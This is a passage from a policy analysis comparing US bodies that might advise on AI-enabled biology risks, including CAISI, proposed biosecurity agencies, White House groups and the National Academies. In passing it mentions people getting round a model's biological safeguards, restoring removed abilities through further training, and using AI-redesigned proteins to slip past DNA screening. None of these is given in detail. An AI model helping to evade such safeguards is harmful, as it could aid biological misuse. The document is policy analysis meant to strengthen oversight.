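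Under the policy, the body will consist of officials and experts in fields such as microbiology, clinical medicine, biosafety, law enforcement, ethics and cybersecurity, but the list does not include AI. A cybersecurity specialist might know how to protect a model's weights from theft, but not whether further training could restore an ability the developers had removed. The body can add experts in "other relevant areas", so it could recruit AI specialists without anyone's permission. But it has little reason to do so while the policy's ban largely excludes purely computational research.

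It is also less independent than its name suggests. The agencies that fund the research will set it up, and officials may sit on it. Members must have no conflicts of interest, but the policy does not give them fixed terms, a budget or protection from dismissal.

### How the designs compare on the five tests

The table rates each design only as a source of advice on AI-enabled biology, so a design could rate poorly and still be a good way to oversee pathogen experiments. The ratings are judgements based on the 2024 bill, the January 2025 proposal and the 2026 policy.

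| Test | Life Sciences Research Security Board | Bioresponsibility Authority | Independent review body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Weak: can decide on federal grants, but has no duty to advise on AI | Fairly strong: must monitor AI and covers private research, but has no power over models | Weak: reviews only potentially dangerous gain-of-function proposals |
| Independence | Fairly strong: fixed terms and limits on dismissal | Fairly strong: separate from research funders, but the director's protection is legally doubtful | Weak: set up by funding agencies, with no protection for members |
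| Expertise | Weak: no AI seat, though an outside panel could help | Moderate: would house the biosecurity board, but does not list computing | Weak to moderate: cybersecurity listed, and members may add other fields |
| Speed | Moderate: 120 days for an ordinary case | Uncertain: promises prompt answers without a fixed deadline | Moderate: 90-day target, but only for grant proposals |
| Access to information | Strong for government records, weak for companies' AI tests | Strong for laboratories it regulates, weak for AI developers | Moderate for grant applicants, weak for AI developers |

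All three designs are weak on access to AI companies' unpublished results, which an adviser on the newest models would need most. The research security board could order agencies to hand over records, including classified ones, but that power would not reach a test result held only by a company with no federal grant. The authority could inspect laboratories, but AI developers would not have to register with it.

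### Reviewing a proposal and advising on a technology

A body that reviews grants decides whether an agency should fund a particular project, whereas an adviser on a technology has to suggest what developers, journals and agencies should do in general, including in cases nobody has proposed yet.

Suppose a university asks NIH to pay for a model that predicts how mutations affect the spread of bird flu, and then to pay for building the ten viruses it scores highest. All three bodies could review the plan to build the viruses. Their members could ask whether the laboratory was safe enough, and whether researchers could answer the same question using harmless particles.

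Now suppose the university drops the viruses and asks only for money to train the model. The review body would probably have nothing to review. The authority could study the subject but might have no rule to apply. The research security board might judge the project high-risk and refuse the grant, but the university could train the model with a foundation's money instead. Other laboratories still wouldn't know what tests their own models should pass before release, and a company that built a similar model without a grant would never submit a proposal.

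Much of the biosecurity board's AI charge is similarly general. NIH wanted to know how to test models, check customers and decide what to publish. No grant applicant would put those questions to a review panel, although the answers would affect thousands of projects.

Individual decisions can gradually produce general rules, as they do in the courts. A panel that had reviewed 50 grants for biological models would know which safeguards scientists tend to promise and which ones fail. But reviews of dangerous research have been too rare to build that kind of knowledge. The health department's special review had received only four referrals by mid-2025.

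Other scientists would also learn little from decisions they could not read. Carrie Wolinetz, who had run the NIH office that administers the biosecurity board, told a Senate hearing in July 2024 that review before funding is inherently less open, because agencies keep grant applications confidential to protect the applicants' ideas (*Prepared Statement of Carrie D. Wolinetz*, 2024). She suggested that agencies could release a review committee's proceedings immediately after the funding decision. The research security board and the review body would each publish a yearly report, but these would help only if they explained the reasoning behind decisions in enough detail for other scientists to apply it.

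General advice, by contrast, only has an effect if someone applies it. The biosecurity board's eight principles from 2016 mattered because the government told agencies to use them on real proposals. A good system would therefore both give general advice and review individual proposals. The authority comes closest, since it would include reviewers, a policy research office and the biosecurity board. Congress could improve the Risky Research Review Act in a similar way by adding two seats for machine-learning specialists and requiring annual public guidance on computational research.

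### Would a new body slow research or repeat existing work?

At the hearing on 11 July 2024, the day after the bill's introduction, Parker called for an independent authority. Wolinetz did not discuss the bill or such an agency by name, but several of her warnings apply to both. By then she worked for a government relations firm specialising in research and higher education, but she said her views were her own.

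She was most concerned that heavy rules would leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak. Once COVID-19 was widespread, for example, restricting research on the virus to maximum-containment laboratories would have drastically reduced the number of scientists working on vaccines and tests. A slow review could similarly delay an AI model that helps vaccine makers choose which variants to prepare for.

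All three designs provide for emergencies. Under the bill, an agency could temporarily fund urgent research if it had no answer after 15 days. The authority could grant time-limited exemptions, and the review body has its 30-day procedure. The most dangerous experiments are also rare. Snyder and colleagues calculate that even if 50 institutions started a project with a potential pandemic pathogen every year, they would make up at most 0.1% of NIH's roughly 58,000 annual awards.

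The bill, however, would affect far more than that 0.1%, because agencies would have to notify the research security board at least 30 days before funding any life-science research. If every NIH award required a notice, each of the 25 staff would receive about 2,300 a year. Most would need only a glance, but the staff would have little time to examine the doubtful ones. The objection about delay is therefore stronger against this bill than against a body that reviews only the riskiest work.

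Wolinetz also warned against rigid rules, and said that AI would make systems based on particular pathogens obsolete sooner. The bill depends partly on a list of named pathogens, though the members could add to it. The 2026 policy avoids such a list, but even some scientists who wanted tighter regulation feared that its vague wording would make the rules less clear, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a journalists' association's summary of a news story. Flexible definitions work better when scientists can get a quick answer about a borderline case, which the authority's advice service is meant to provide.

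A new body could also duplicate existing ones. Snyder and colleagues count at least eight federal programmes with some responsibility for biosafety and biosecurity, and want to combine many of their functions. Parker pointed to the United Kingdom, which puts biosafety oversight in a department that neither funds life-science research nor manages laboratories. He thought this reduced conflicts of interest and gave scientists one place to go for expertise.

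The bill would leave the existing programmes separate. If Congress passed it without changing the 2026 policy, one experiment might need a recommendation from the review body and then a vote by the research security board. The National Biodefense Science Board, whose remit already includes biotechnology, would also remain.

The bill would authorise $30 million a year for an independent body, about 50 times the estimated budget of a repaired biosecurity board. By comparison, Parker put the cost of the entire Federal Select Agent Program at $26.5 million in 2016. The bill's figure is a reasonable price for reviewing grants across the government, but it would be a lot to spend for advice on AI alone.

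### Political appointments and scientists' trust

Presidential appointments could make a new body less dependent on NIH but more dependent on the White House. The bill would require the president to ignore political affiliation and to consider candidates suggested by leaders of both parties on two congressional committees, though he would not have to choose any of them. He could dismiss members only for reasons such as neglect of duty, and would have to explain each dismissal to Congress within ten days.

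Critics of the vaccine committee were able to use FACA's balance rule in court. That rule would not apply to the research security board, because the board would be an agency with the power to make decisions, not an advisory committee. Scientists who objected to its members would have to rely on the qualifications set out in the bill and on the Senate.

Wolinetz worried about a scientific version of "minority rule", in which policymakers give a vocal minority more weight than the evidence supports. Five votes on the nine-member research security board could end federal funding for a line of research. Depending on which president chose them, members might oppose almost any restriction on AI models or see every design tool as a potential weapon. Officials can ignore a bad report from an advisory board, but an agency would have to obey a bad decision by the research security board. The best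 counterargument is that the present system is also biased, because agencies judge research they want to fund. That is a good reason to move decisions about individual grants elsewhere, but general advice on AI does not need to be binding.

Some scientists may distrust any new overseer. Snyder and colleagues consulted more than 30 experts. Several biosafety and biosecurity professionals welcomed the proposal, but some life scientists thought existing oversight was sufficient, or that even an attempt to simplify it would disrupt their work. Parker told senators that independent oversight "is not a condemnation of the scientific system" and would help rebuild public trust. There is little evidence that it would. Surveys cited in the January 2025 proposal show that trust in scientists has fallen since the pandemic and that most Americans think COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but they don't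 show that a new agency would restore trust.

Scientists' trust probably depends more on what happens when they report a mistake. Under the bill, an applicant who knowingly made a false statement about a project's risks could face proceedings to bar them from federal funding. Snyder and colleagues would also punish deliberate or reckless violations, but would treat most other problems as chances to learn. They want the incident board to work in separate offices from the regulators and have only limited, formal contact with them.

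The same separation would be useful for AI. A university team would be more willing to tell an adviser that outsiders had restored a dangerous ability in its published model if it could not lose its grants for reporting it. The incident board would deal with laboratory accidents, but Congress could also let it take reports of failed AI safeguards.

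## Could AI safety institutes, the White House or the National Academies give the advice instead?

CAISI, the White House and the National Academies could all give advice without a new law. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, already tests some companies' models before release, while a new biosecurity agency would have to start by asking AI companies for unpublished test results. The White House has promised to set up a group of officials to follow AI in biology. The National Academies has finished one long study of the subject and started another.

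### CAISI's access to unreleased models

By October 2026, the Trump administration had renamed CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI's access to models depends on agreements with companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first ones in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before deployment and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CyberScoop reports that CAISI has worked with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether their models could help someone hack computers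 or build biological or nuclear weapons.

If a company's own results suggested that its next model was unusually good at virology, CAISI could test the model with its own questions in the weeks before release and report a weak safeguard before any customer found it. The biosecurity board has never had access like this, and its fastest answer took a few months.

However, the agreements are voluntary, and those announced cover only five companies. They also do little for testing the many biological design tools that universities publish. CAISI can download those without permission, but it needs time and staff to test them. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, recommends that CAISI lead tests of the most advanced design tools, including non-commercial ones, with help from a federal taskforce and safety institutes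 abroad.

In October 2024, seven weeks before NIH gave the board its AI charge, CAISI published a request for information on chemical and biological models in the Federal Register. Its 23 questions covered many of the same topics as the charge. For example, CAISI asked whether one test could work for different kinds of model, which datasets could make a published model more dangerous after further training, and what new risks arise when several models work together in an automated laboratory. The comment period ran until 3 December, so it was still open when the board met on 21 November.

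The institute planned to post every reply unedited, and warned people to leave out confidential information. That works well for collecting ideas about testing methods, but nobody could safely use it to describe a failed safeguard. The institute also said only that the replies might inform its approach. A small office can lose much of its biology expertise when one or two people leave. The institute's contact for the request, Stephanie Guerra, has since moved to RAND, a research organisation, where she led a 2026 report on preventing AI-enabled biological attacks.

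The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* proposes that CAISI work with agencies that know more about biological risks. Together they would start from the worst outcomes, above all pandemics, identify the AI abilities that could contribute to them, and design tests for those abilities. This would use CAISI's skills well, because its staff could design sound tests while virologists elsewhere judged whether a correct answer mattered in a laboratory.

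### Small, leaderless and silent

CAISI receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The biosecurity board's charter implies a cost of roughly $218,000 per full-time post. At that rate, CAISI's whole budget would pay for about 46 people and leave nothing for computing or laboratory work. Those people would have to cover cybersecurity and CAISI's other subjects as well as biology. The budget is still about 17 times the estimated cost of a repaired biosecurity board.

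CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, left in July. In early November CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was doing the job in addition to his own.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its research. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report from June 2026, says that administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order. CAISI had published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro as recently as 1 May, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). Since the pause, one of CAISI's partners, the company Scale, has released DualChem, which came out in October. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI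 partnership* (2026) describes it as a way for government agencies to judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. A similar public test for biology would answer part of the AI charge.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry, while others think that closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, and although more money would improve the tests, journal editors and universities cannot use a finding that stays inside the government.

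Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues for writing CAISI into law. That would make CAISI harder to abolish but might not keep it active. The biosecurity board has been in law since 2022 but has not held a public meeting since November 2024. A useful law would also give CAISI a duty to publish and a director the president could not easily dismiss.

Britain's AI Security Institute shows what a larger budget makes possible. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies that the British institute gets roughly $80 million a year. It also tests models before release under voluntary agreements, and it has continued to publish. In December 2025 it released a report on trends across the models it had tested, with sections on chemistry and biology. Reporting trends shows the public how quickly models are improving without revealing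 any one company's secrets.

The British institute is part of a government department, so ministers could interfere with it too. It also could not replace an American adviser. It can tell NIH how well models answer virology questions, but it has no reason to work out how NIH should write its grant conditions.

### NIST's new work on DNA orders

The November 2026 policy on synthetic DNA gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, a more definite job in biosecurity. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST must write standards for the suppliers who screen orders, and protocols for testing how well they do it. The policy also covers benchtop machines, which let laboratories make their own DNA.

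AI makes these tests harder to design. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which researchers used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programmes missed them. NIST could therefore send suppliers a mixture of known toxin sequences, harmless sequences that resemble them, and AI-altered versions of the toxins. A supplier that caught only the known toxins would need better software, and one that rejected most of the harmless sequences would inconvenience ordinary laboratories.

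NIST should learn a lot from this work about what design tools can do. It already has a programme with the DNA industry to find ways to reduce the risks of such tools. But screening takes place after a model has produced a design, so the new standards will not cover whether a university should publish the model.

### A White House group of officials

In the 2026 policy on high-risk research, the U.S. government promised that OSTP would convene an interagency group to monitor advances where biology meets AI, including computer-based research. The policy sets deadlines of 90, 120 and 180 days for other steps, but none for convening this group. It also doesn't list the group's members or require a report.

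It is unclear whether the group has met. OSTP could have convened it without telling the public, and the Congressional Research Service's November briefing on AI and biosecurity does not mention it.

A group of officials would have several advantages. FACA does not apply to a committee whose members are all federal employees, so the group could meet the day after a worrying discovery without announcing the meeting. Members with security clearances could hear intelligence about people seeking biological weapons. The officials who write the rules could also take part, so the group would not have to wait years for another agency to respond to a good idea.

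But such a group might overlook objections that an outsider would raise immediately. For example, officials who want to close a federal archive of virus data to the public might agree in a week to let scientists send their questions to a secure server. A vaccine researcher could have told them that her company's lawyers would never let it send unpublished sequences to a government computer. Officials can telephone individual scientists, but other scientists would not know whom the officials had consulted or what they had heard.

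The group would be least independent when it judged the government's own choices. Its members would come from agencies that pay for biological datasets and want scientists to use them. Without a public record, outsiders could not tell whether members had weighed the risks of a dataset or accepted the funding agency's view.

The White House could get outside opinions from other bodies. President Trump has asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks, according to the Associated Press (AP). The report may cover biology, although the White House did not say so in the statement the AP quoted.

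### The June 2026 order and its secret framework

The White House may soon know more about unreleased models than any other possible adviser. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on 2 June, Trump told officials to design a voluntary framework for early access to the most capable models. It works in three steps:

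1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model.
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who also get early access.

The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order is mainly about computer security. Officials must set the threshold for a covered model through classified tests of its "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order does not mention biology, NIH or the health department. It gives NIST only a consulting role, although Transformer mentions reports that CAISI would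 play a crucial part in the voluntary standards.

This threshold may work fairly well for general-purpose models. Those that are best at hacking are often also among the best at science, so officials might receive most of the models that worry biologists and could test them for both cyber and biological dangers. A specialised tool such as Evo 2 would never qualify, because it generates DNA and cannot attack a computer network. A company could also release a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at planning virus experiments, and the framework would not give officials early access to it.

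Officials may have filled this gap in the framework itself, but the public cannot check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalised the framework in August without releasing it.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models to pass any test whose questions they had seen. But officials could safely say whether they test for biological risks, which agency's biologists take part, and what happens when a model fails. Without that information, a university cannot know whether the government has examined the chatbot its scientists use.

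Biologists do not seem to have had much influence on recent White House decisions about AI. According to Transformer, Politico's list of the officials involved in deciding how to respond to Anthropic's Mythos included the national cyber director, the treasury and commerce secretaries, and several White House aides. Nobody on the list held a post in health or biology. Congress has also concentrated on computer security. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes a letter in which two senators asked for a comprehensive approach to AI safety but singled out cyber threats. They addressed it to OSTP's director and to the director of national intelligence, who chairs a new White House task force.

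Raj Panjabi thinks voluntary safeguards are not enough, and in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), he calls for clear triggers that would make the government act before a crisis. An interagency group could choose those triggers. If it published them, developers and outside scientists could tell officials when a model had reached one.

### The National Academies' separate rules

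The National Academies is much more independent of the White House. Congress gave it a separate section of FACA in 1997. A federal agency may use an Academies committee's advice only if the agency did not manage or control the committee. The Academies must publish the names of proposed members, let people comment on them, and disclose any conflict of interest it considers unavoidable. Sessions for gathering information are normally public, but members may deliberate in private, and no government officer has to call or approve their meetings.

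These rules would have helped with the AI charge. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for the study that became *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the committee finished the study and the Academies published it that March. The biosecurity board did not answer its AI charge after the same change of government.

The study took about as long as the board's own reviews. It appeared about 16 months after Biden's order, including the time the Defense Department needed to arrange a contract, while the board took 19 months on gain-of-function research and about 12 on its last review. An Academies committee also has no right to see a company's unpublished results, so it would have to rely on what developers chose to share.

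The National Academies usually need a sponsor to pay for a study, and the sponsor helps decide the question. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, for example, is paying for their current study of medical countermeasures. According to the Academies, the committee will recommend ways to manage AI's biosecurity risks, advise developers on preventing people from getting round safeguards, and look for gaps in oversight. But its report is for those who fund and develop vaccines and other countermeasures, so it may include little advice on ordinary university research or customer checks.

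A committee also disbands after it reports, which is a problem when the subject needs constant attention. The National Academies' 2025 committee recognised this and addressed its "if-then" recommendation to the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute. For instance, if scientists linked many viral sequences to how sick each virus makes people, officials would test whether AI models could use the link to predict or design virulence. They could run these tests in a closed computing environment.

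The recommendation suited CAISI's skills, with the Defense Department providing knowledge of threats. It is unclear whether either wrote the strategy. Panjabi was still asking for triggers 19 months after the report came out.

### Who should test biological AI?

Outside experts broadly agree that somebody should test powerful biological models before release. They differ over who should do it.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology wants Congress to create a single entity, preferably in the Commerce Department. The commission complains that the government took 13 years to update its guidance on screening DNA orders and 10 years to modernise its oversight of dual use research. The new entity would test equipment and advanced tools in laboratories, fund research on safeguards, and collect reports of problems without punishing the people who submit them. It would also take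 over the Federal Select Agent Program and enforce DNA screening.

The commission chose the Commerce Department partly for its culture of promoting innovation. That culture might make companies more willing to cooperate, but the department would then both promote an industry and judge its dangers, which is much the same conflict that critics see at NIH. NTI supports the idea but wants the entity to be independent and to coordinate with CAISI on AI. The two offices would have overlapping duties unless Congress clearly divided the work.

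The proposal is also due to lose its main advocate, NSCEB, which will dissolve in December 2026 according to its *About the Commissioners*.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private group now at the Atlantic Council, recommends secure facilities for testing general-purpose, open-weight and specialised biological models before deployment, but does not say who should run them. It points out that developers need government information about biological threats to build good safeguards, while agencies need access to advanced commercial models to understand the dangers. The best host would therefore have security clearances and the companies' trust. CAISI comes closest, but it would need more biologists.

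Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, at Harvard's Belfer Center, want high-risk models to undergo compulsory biosecurity tests before release. A federal entity "such as" CAISI would set the standards, and companies that arranged independent audits and strong safeguards could receive tax credits or some protection from lawsuits. A separate federal office would govern biological data. Compulsory tests would remove one of CAISI's main weaknesses, which is that companies can refuse to cooperate. They would also make White House interference more serious, because political staff could influence findings that companies legally had to act on.

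A separate data office makes sense, because people who know how to test a chatbot may know little about virus measurements. But a university that had trained a model on sensitive data might need advice from both offices, and they could disagree. Someone would still have to consider the model and its data together, as NIH asked the board to do.

### What has happened to the seven tasks?

Other bodies have worked on parts of the AI charge, though none appears to have addressed all of it. They have made the most progress on testing, but much of that work is secret. NIST has also developed the guidance that NIH wanted the board to build on. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) asked NIST to state explicitly that the first draft covered biological models and to give them their own section. NIST's second draft, in January 2025, added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse.

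AI companies mostly decide for themselves how to check their customers and test their safeguards. OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 to people who find a general way round ChatGPT's biological safeguards. The Congressional Research Service describes a case Anthropic reported in September 2026, in which some users got round the company's biological safeguards and its restrictions on certain regions. They were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm. An outside adviser could ask whether the safeguards were too weak, or so strict that legitimate researchers felt they had to avoid them.

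Private researchers have done more on choosing precautions. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that RAND and the organisation Helena held in January 2026 to discuss ways of reducing the risks. That August, RAND published the report led by Guerra. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) summarises the report's nine measures, which range from controlling sensitive information to detecting misuse. Guerra told Owens that the country could build large new biological datasets and still use tiered access to restrict the most easily misused ones to legitimate scientists.

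Nobody appears to have taken on training scientists to handle the risks of models and datasets. The 2026 policy requires yearly training at federally funded institutions, but that training covers dangerous gain-of-function research, so a computational biologist could complete it every year without learning how to decide whether to publish a model's weights.

| Task in the AI charge | Who has worked on it since | What is still missing |
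|---|---|---|
| Weigh the risks and benefits of publishing computational work | National Academies, at its April 2025 workshop | Agreed criteria that an editor could apply |
| Advise on sharing results, datasets and models | The same workshop; RAND, according to Owens; Sherwood-Randall and colleagues | A government decision on who may use sensitive data |
| Educate scientists and help institutions manage misuse | Nobody, for computational work | Training on models and datasets |
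| Test what models can and will do | CAISI, the British institute and AI companies | Published CAISI methods for biology, and regular tests of design tools |
| Apply NIST's guidance to biology | NIST, in its second draft | Advice on releasing datasets and research results |
| Advise on safeguards and customer checks | AI companies, for their own products | Independent advice on which checks are good enough |
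| Choose precautions in proportion to risks and benefits | RAND; Sherwood-Randall and colleagues; the National Academies, in a study still under way | An official answer that funders and developers could use |
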